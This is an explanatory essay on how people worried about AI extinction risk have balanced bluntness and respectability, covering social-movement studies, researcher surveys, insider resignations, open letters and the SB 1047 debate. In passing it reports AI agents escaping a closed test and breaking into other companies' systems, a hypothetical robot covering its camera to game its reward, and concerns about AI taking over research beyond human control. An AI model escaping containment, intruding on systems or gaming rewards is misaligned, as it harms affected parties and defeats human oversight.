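Stubborn people can have the same effect as missing connections, because they keep testing an option that looks bad until its merits show. A mild tendency to favour evidence for one's existing beliefs can help a group in a similar way. But Zollman warns, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that if people have extreme opinions and also see little of each other's evidence, the disagreement becomes too stable and the group does worse than with either alone. If the researcher moves to an AI safety institute, she can be stubborn as long as she keeps reading her critics, but if she hears less from them,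 she should be readier to change her mind.

She should also decide in advance what would make her stop dissenting. In the dispute over repeated runs, she might repeat 30 published comparisons and drop the complaint if nearly all the improvements survive. A rule like this is much harder to write for AI risk, since both she and her colleagues expect years without a catastrophe.

Kummerfeld and Zollman found that exploration has a free-rider problem. The person who tests an unpromising option takes the risk, while everyone learns from the result, so people explore less than would be best for the group. Wu and O'Connor conclude that deliberately encouraging stubbornness or isolation is a poor solution. They prefer funders who coordinate what people work on, rules that make companies share their research, and more support for work by scholars the field tends to overlook. For example, a funder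 can pay ten people to test an unpopular idea whether or not they believe it.

### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Dissenters can also divide up by tone, with some blunt and others diplomatic, as groups worried about AI have done. The blunt ones may make the others look reasonable, or they may make the whole cause look irrational. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change, everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of another group in the same movement varied. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The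 moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

The other group's actions produced this effect, but radical aims did not. The researcher therefore can't assume that "one in five" will sound moderate just because someone else is saying "95 per cent" on television. Reading a short description online is also very different from living through years of protests, and participants give up nothing by expressing support for a group.

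*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, examines a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a well-known moderate group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose about three percentage points, from roughly half.

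That is a small change, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protests. The United Nations climate conference took place the same month, so some people may have followed climate news more closely, which could have raised both their awareness of one group and their support for the other.

The radical group itself may lose support even when it produces such a benefit. In earlier experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movement that used them. The damage can also spread to a whole movement. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza had a survey under way in 2016 when rioting broke out in Barcelona, and they estimated that the riots cut support for 15-M, the Spanish anti-austerity movement, by 12 percentage points on average.

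These results are compatible if people reward moderates they can tell apart from the radicals and punish a movement they see as one group. Friends of the Earth had its own name and a decades-old reputation, but an academic specialty may look like a single group to outsiders. All these studies also measured the public's support for movements, and none tested whether an extreme forecast makes experts more likely to believe a milder one.

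Dividing the roles is honest only if people say what they believe. If the researcher said 95 per cent to make a colleague's 20 sound sensible, she would be lying, just as she would if she said 5. But she needn't ask people who do believe 95 to keep quiet for her sake. She can give her own figure and reasons, and say where she disagrees with theirs.

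## How have people worried about AI risk balanced respectability and bluntness?

When Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to build a machine smarter than people as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. He was in his early twenties and hadn't attended high school or university, so he had no academic reputation to lose. The institute relied on private donors, and he published mostly online, where no reviewer could make him tone anything down.

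But this approach meant that machine-learning researchers rarely read his work, because it appeared outside their journals and conferences, used unfamiliar vocabulary, and came from an author with no degree.

He did influence some of the people who later built AI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the institute's annual conference. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in general AI, helping DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside the Overton window, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This was close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. Many of his readers had accepted that general AI was possible without accepting that it would be fatal.

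### A philosopher and a textbook author

Nick Bostrom made many of the same arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he was a professor at Oxford, and Oxford University Press published the book. He told readers near the start that many of his points were probably wrong, and he asked mainly for more research on how to control superintelligent machines, which removed most of the urgency from the arguments. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and in January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Many specialists were unmoved. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, said that year that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

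Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider, because he had co-written the textbook that most of the field had learned AI from. From 2014 he argued in public that the field's usual approach, building machines to pursue a fixed objective, would become dangerous as the machines improved. This took time from his other research, but he kept his chair at Berkeley and opened a research centre there in 2016. He is probably the best example in this history of Hollander's credit, since he had done decades of orthodox work first. But he was also extremely competent, so his case can't separate the effect of conformity from that of competence any better than the experiments did.

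The computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the main American AI society in 2016. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that the experts weren't worried. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe responded that he hadn't asked about risk, and that people can worry about something they expect to be decades away.

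### Vases and cleaning robots

The same year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, or covers its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. They sorted such failures into five research problems that a doctoral student could start work on at once. They also wrote that people could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion too speculative.

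Those of the six who feared catastrophe were choosing what to emphasize, not softening their views. Christiano was openly discussing the larger danger on his blog. But a reader could work on all five problems without suspecting that anyone feared something worse than small accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase.

If the aim was to change what researchers work on, this approach did better than anything before it. Other researchers cited the paper thousands of times, and AI companies hired safety teams. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a way to train systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, and OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT. Some people who worry about AI think this method did more to make chatbots profitable than to make AI safe. The growth in safety research may also owe less to the paper than to AI systems becoming good enough to fail in ways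 that interested researchers.

### One sentence and many names

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, a charity called the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused its training.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and he said that a part of him regretted his life's work. He was 75, wealthy and eminent, so he gave up much less by speaking out than a younger employee would have, and few people could have drawn as much attention to the same argument. He won a Nobel Prize the following year.

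Hinton has sometimes given two figures, as Lewis recommends. In 2024 he said his own impression was that the risk was above 50 per cent, but that he usually said 10 to 20 because other people he knew thought it was lower. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, possibly within a decade, did not seem unreasonable.

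In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

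People who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign the statement because it gave no probability, mechanism or policy. For the same reason, a reader could not tell whether a signatory put the risk at 1 per cent or 90. But after May 2023 nobody could plausibly claim that only outsiders took extinction seriously. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that mentioned catastrophic risks from AI, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* says that concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy, and these governments did not try to change the pace of development.

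*Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects the objections. Some critics accused the signatories of trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. Others said they were ignoring harms AI was already causing, or pointed out that some of them ran the companies and could have paused development themselves. The signatories had chosen eminent names to gain credibility, but those names made these critics suspicious. Morris's adviser has the same problem, because her listeners ask what she would gain if they believed her.

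### Saying it plainly

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter asking for a six-month pause, because he thought it understated the danger. In *Time* magazine he called for a worldwide shutdown and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In 2024 his institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that it would put public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time and wanted to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced systems. They gave up much of their technical programme and any chance of sounding moderate. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that such bluntness damages credibility less than people expect.

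Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers protest outside the offices of AI companies, which makes it harder for them to advise anyone confidentially. ControlAI, a British group, warns about extinction in nearly as stark terms, but does so in private meetings with individual legislators. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. A group can evidently argue for radical conclusions in a conventional way, although backing a campaign commits a legislator to very little.

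At the same time, people in the United States who worried about AI risk were on the defensive. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene translation of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, described how GPT-5 had disappointed many who expected a large step towards human-level AI. David Sacks, President Trump's main AI adviser, said that the predictions of doom had been wrong. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent general AI a harmful distraction.

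Less than a year later, heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace. The campaigners' tone had changed too little to explain such a quick reversal, which more likely came from what the AI systems had done in the meantime.

### What researchers say when somebody asks them

AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys, has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about very bad outcomes in four surveys. In 2016 it asked them to divide a probability of 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 it has also asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

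| Survey | Researchers in the results | Response rate | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (for "extremely bad") |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

AI Impacts did not publish the results from December 2024 until September 2026, so the results describe opinion before the events of summer 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

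The doubling of the median overstates the change. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their answers. The mean rose less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 per cent. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reported that between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers had already given more than 10 per cent in 2023, depending on the wording of the question.

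Most of the invited researchers did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually worried. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think such a bias did not produce the 2023 result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of people who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't dominate the survey, but it also means that some of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question, like the Swiss students who gave their views on trade unions.

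Researchers give less alarming answers to other questions. When Cian O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk, though the response rate was just 4 per cent. The 3 per cent result and a 10 per cent risk estimate can both be right, as Portfolio notes, because someone can take such a risk seriously and still worry more from day to day about fake news. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. In a 2022 survey, 327 computational linguists were not asked for a probability, and 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

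Most of the researcher's colleagues say less than one in a hundred, which is well below the typical answer. It would have been below the typical answer in 2016 too, before anyone had signed a statement about extinction. The strategies may have changed what researchers were willing to say in public more than what they believed. Nobody has good evidence on this because no one surveyed the field before the campaigning began.

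### Staying in a company or leaving it

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists wrote about such agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned.

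Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI's aims in line with people's, did not resign, but he wrote in a post, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", which was quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, though he said present models posed little risk.

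Coxon and Hubinger made each other more credible. A cynic could dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee and suspect Hubinger of advertising his employer's product, but it is harder to explain why both would make the same claim if insiders didn't believe it. Others soon joined them. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as saying Coxon was right. Jason Wolfe, who still worked at OpenAI, called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

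Later that month Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their reasons for staying or leaving. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

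People who stay at AI companies can test the newest models and object before a release. They can also misjudge how much this achieves, and a good salary makes that easier. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 after finding it harder to influence the direction of the technology, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*. People who leave can speak more freely, but their inside knowledge soon becomes dated. A resignation also makes news only once, and will probably attract less attention as more people resign.

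The interviews don't show how many employees agree. Palisade found people through its own contacts, safety staff were overrepresented, and those with something to say were more likely to accept. The estimates are also hard to compare. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a timeframe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

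### The letter and the essay of 2026

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, distanced himself from the bluntest campaigners. He complained that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. At the World Economic Forum that month, he and the head of Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that countries could agree on one, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

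On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 within a week, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

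The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That was less than the title suggested when a local station's website ran CNN's report as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (6abc, 2026). The letter set no date or level of danger at which anyone would have to slow down. That restraint made it easy to support, and OpenAI itself endorsed it. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

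Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why each company hesitates to slow down first. The companies are in the same position as Hanson's salmon. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and staff while the others carry on, so each may keep racing even if all would prefer to slow down together.

Amodei went further on 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then reaching an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and finally getting countries to cooperate. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, also supported a deliberate pace, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, said a slowdown would not happen.

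President Trump also ruled one out because he feared China would gain the advantage, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. Voters seemed less opposed. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, ending on 20 September, in which 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

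Irving thought the companies overstated the need to coordinate, since any of them could stop on its own. A chief executive who says "we should all slow down" gets credit for caution and can keep building until everyone else agrees. Amodei may still have been sincere, because stopping alone might hand the lead to a less careful company. But his essay is weaker evidence of what he believes than a decision that set his company back would be.

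In early October, Hinton, Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and others published a paper on the risk that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control. They asked governments to put inspectors inside the leading companies, require reports on how much research is automated, and consider limits on how quickly capabilities grow. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity. This let them lend their standing to the proposals without committing their employers.

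By November, Christiano, who had helped write about cleaning robots in 2016, was calling for a pause. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. At the end of the month, Meta's chief AI officer published an essay warning that superintelligence was arriving, according to *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026).

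### Which claims are still contrarian?

A researcher can now say that AI might cause human extinction, and that the chance is worth taking seriously, without departing from her field. In the December 2024 survey, 72 per cent of respondents also wanted more research on AI safety. Yeni Akit reported that Anthropic planned to tell prospective investors that advanced AI could create catastrophic or existential risks. A figure of 10 per cent for this risk has become so standard that chatbots repeat it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and found a median answer of 10.0 per cent. The models had probably learned from the published surveys, so their agreement is not further evidence.

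The word "catastrophe" can make the agreement look wider than it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, so someone could expect a very expensive cyberattack and still think extinction absurd.

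Researchers are divided about the pace of AI development. In December 2024, 34 per cent thought a faster global pace would be best for the next five years, 34 per cent preferred a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Only 9 per cent wanted it much slower, up from 5 per cent. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent of them wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. Opinion may have shifted a good deal in those two years, but the Cybernews sample is small and the question was different.

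So support for a halt is still a minority view, and belief in near-certain extinction is even further from the mainstream. Three quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction below 25 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky regards it as almost inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Some informed people, such as the writer Ramez Naam, also doubt that AI research is about to accelerate out of control. Naam set out his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* two weeks after Amodei's essay.

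### Who pays for speaking now?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" risked little, particularly at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed it, and at OpenAI, which had endorsed it. The executives risked somewhat more. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Business Today reports that many investors sold technology stocks after the calls for a slowdown. An employee who says her own company should stop, whatever its competitors do, still risks her job and her shares.

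Governments can impose larger penalties than colleagues can. The Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Although that dispute was not about extinction, it gives a company that wants to defy the White House over the pace of AI reason to fear a similar penalty.

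Academics may now risk their reputations more than people in industry do when they give the same warnings. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at AI companies that it would lead to explosive growth, so a warning about runaway progress that sounds routine at Anthropic could still sound eccentric in a computer science department.

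The researcher's estimate of one in five is twice the median in the 2024 survey and close to the mean. If she tells her colleagues this, they, rather than she, would have to explain why they differ from the field. This won't help her if she also wants a halt. It would help a doctoral student less, because she needs references from people she works with.

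## Does blunt talk about AI catastrophe cost advocates credibility?

Many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction talk to politicians about other risks, such as terrorists using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, because they expect a warning about extinction to make them look foolish. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that this caution is mostly unnecessary and often does harm. He was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, and used the essay to ask readers to order it. The book gave him some evidence that few others had, but also a stake in how people interpreted it.

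### What Soares claims

Soares thinks milder worries are often no easier to accept than the real one. He describes urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, which was that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would wipe everyone out. He thought this could start within three years.

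Listeners also notice evasion. Someone who expects extinction but argues about deepfakes is pressing a concern they consider secondary. Soares says in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that such arguments tend to sound slightly off, for the same reasons the speaker considers the issue secondary. The listener then concludes that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and looks for a better ally.

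This is a problem for the advice to rely on emphasis instead of softening. Mowshowitz often emphasises ordinary dangers himself, but in *AI #123* he says he thinks people who do this should add a clause saying they also worry about superintelligence, so that nobody can later accuse them of having hidden it.

Soares also thinks that listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious and widely shared concern. This is plausible, but it makes his advice hard to refute, because whenever blunt talk fails, he can say that the speaker seemed ashamed.

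Finally, Soares argues that a law against deepfakes would not stop a company from building superintelligence. He accepts that some measures would help with both problems, but he doubts that governments will solve the larger one by accident. He also thinks there may be too little time to start by talking to legislators about familiar dangers and work up slowly to the risk of extinction.

Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of what people say, so a courageous person can still be polite. She can tell a senator that he needn't agree, explain what she believes, and offer to work with him on other things meanwhile. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says it is cowardly, for example, to argue that "even if you think the chance is very small, it's worth focusing on" when the speaker thinks the chance is large.

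Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Soares about a lot but agrees that people shouldn't sound ashamed. He points out that someone speaking plainly might say that there is a real threat and society should do more about it, not necessarily that everyone will die. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, warns against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious, a fault someone had criticised in one of his own talks. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they may feel unable to ask questions. Soares agrees that people shouldn't condescend.

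The researcher could follow all of this advice at once by telling her department, "I put it at one in five, which I know will sound high to many of you," and then explaining why.

### Seven readers and a dinner

Soares's best evidence is how people responded to advance copies of the book, which is about as blunt as its title. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national-security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time.

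Those are good results for such an alarming book, but seven people are too few to show much about a profession. Even in a random sample, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 29 and 96 per cent. These seven weren't a random sample, since somebody had to think of them and find a way to reach them. There was also no comparison with a milder book, which the same people might have praised just as warmly or more warmly.

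Some of those who praised the book did not say they agreed with it. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the issue demands attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but said this might be a failure of his imagination and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists gave the strongest endorsement, calling the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity.

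Shanahan may be the most informative of the six on credibility. He disagreed with the central claim but still thought the people making it were worth listening to, which is the least that blunt speakers hope for from people they fail to persuade.

Most famous people who received an unsolicited email didn't answer. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Soares says nearly everyone he reached through a distant personal connection responded well, but he admits he lost track of the attempts and may have forgotten some failures.

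All six national-security professionals who gave statements were best known for government posts they had already left. Some sitting members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them had agreed to endorse it publicly when Soares wrote the essay. They may have praised it only to be polite, since private praise carried no risk. Or they may have found the book convincing and feared what voters, donors or colleagues would say. If so, blunt talk hadn't hurt the authors' credibility with these members, who still expected to lose credibility themselves if they repeated it.

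The dinner is even weaker evidence. An official who dines with people worried about AI is probably more worried than most, and this one already believed the blunt message. The other guests wasted an opportunity by talking about Iran, but the story doesn't show that blunt talk would have persuaded an official who thought extinction was science fiction.

A friend who had helped draft an AI bill in California, and who thought Soares's advice about it was wrong, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. That earlier disagreement gives the reaction more weight, though the friend was still unsure whether the bill should have been bolder.

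### The bill that both sides claim

That bill was SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, on Scott Alexander's blog, traces the bill partly to an acquaintance of his who explained AI risk to a state senator. She worked out what to say during the drive to the senator's office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken what she said seriously and was looking for ways to help.

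The bill itself was modest. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the amended version covered only models that cost at least $100 million to develop, and it would mainly have required companies to write and publish safety plans. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which understates it a little because the state could also have sued a company whose model caused a disaster.

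Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. His friend thought the veto showed that this advice was wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have survived. Soares thought the veto showed that the advice was right. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz described regulation as a gift to China, and J.D. Vance as a way for large companies to keep out small ones. Neither seemed to realise that anyone was trying to prevent extinction. Soares thought this was understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for much more than annual reports.

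He conceded that each of them could fit the veto to what they already believed, so it didn't favour either view.

Shlegeris argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents would have switched to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill certainly wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed directly at the risk of extinction, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He remembered telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that he might be remembering his advice too favorably.

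So Shlegeris and Soares were partly judging the bill by different standards. Shlegeris's objection is strong if the bill was meant to become law, and Soares hardly answers it. But if it was meant to teach politicians what the danger is, a bill that explains the danger and fails could be worth more than one that passes without explaining it, though politicians can also conclude from a failed bill that the
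subject is a losing one.

Mowshowitz doubts that tougher rules would have helped SB 1047, but he thinks its chances would have improved if its supporters had spoken more frankly about extinction. Opponents had noticed the fear of extinction behind the bill and attacked it as the work of doomsayers anyway, so its supporters were criticized for that fear without getting to make the argument for it.

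Newsom's stated reasons don't settle the matter. He complained that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but omits the earlier bill's liability for disasters. This fits the friend's view that a milder bill could pass. It also fits Mowshowitz's view, because the catastrophic risks the law covers include an AI system escaping its developer's control. Another year of AI progress might also have been enough to change Newsom's mind about either bill.

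### Speaking at 25 per cent and at 90

Soares believes that people who worry about AI often sound hesitant because they are thinking about their disagreements with each other. For example, when a legislator asks how bad things look, an adviser might give a long, uncertain answer because she is torn between friends who put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and friends who put it at 90. Soares thinks both groups agree that building superintelligence with so little understanding is reckless, and that the adviser should start by saying so.

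Shlegeris doubted that this explains much of the hesitancy. Another participant in the discussion raised a more basic objection. He said that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent can't honestly announce that "this is ridiculous and should stop" without saying how it should stop, because a badly managed halt could make things worse. He compared people who do this to Iranian leftists who rightly insisted that the Shah's regime had to end but fared badly under what replaced it.

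Some invented numbers show why the estimate matters. Suppose a well-run halt would cut the risk to 5 per cent, and a badly run one would raise it by 5 percentage points. The researcher starts at 20 per cent. If *q* is the chance that a halt would be well run, it reduces the risk on average only if

5*q* + 25(1 − *q*) < 20,

which means *q* has to be above one in four. For someone who starts at 90 per cent, the same sum is 5*q* + 95(1 − *q*) < 90, and *q* only has to be above about one in eighteen. The two could agree about how companies behave and how well governments would manage a halt, and still disagree about whether to call for one.

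A third person in the discussion thought many people who give the lower figure make the opposite mistake. They would like AI development to stop if that could be done safely, but outsiders only hear them say that stopping is naive and careful progress is better. The participant who had raised the objection admitted he had sometimes done this, and said he was trying to say more often that he wished companies weren't building such systems.

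So the researcher can be blunt without being as certain as Yudkowsky. She can say that a one-in-five chance of killing everyone is far too high, that she would prefer companies not to take it, and that she doesn't know whether governments could manage a halt well.

### Do warnings about extinction distract the public?

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

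The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more whatever they read. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of worry and spend it on extinction. But reading a few headlines is not like following the news for years. The experiments also leave open whether extinction warnings crowd other harms out of parliaments and newspapers, since a legislature can't divide its attention as easily as a person can.

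The result also goes against part of Soares's case. If people care more about immediate harms, a campaigner who starts with those harms may find the public more receptive, even if some officials want to talk about superintelligence.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about AI, not whether readers think less of the person giving the warning. Someone could test that by repeating the Dr Wilson experiment with a fictional machine-learning researcher. The fictional researcher might tell some readers that AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, others that it will help criminals, and others that companies should halt.

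Suppose half the readers normally trust her. An experiment would need about 1,560 people for each statement to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent. Finding that many members of the public online is easy, but finding enough AI researchers would be very hard, since AI Impacts' latest survey had only about that many in total. With 90 legislators for each statement, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 50 to 30 per cent.

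### Briefing lawmakers

The fullest account of talking bluntly to legislators comes from the British group ControlAI. In May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the group's briefings, described what she had learned from more than 70 of them since late 2024. Roughly a third of the legislators sat in the House of Commons, a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the devolved parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She found that very few were well informed about AI and its risks.

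That finding supports Soares in one respect. A legislator who has barely heard the argument hasn't had a chance to reject it, so advocates may be wrong to expect hostility.

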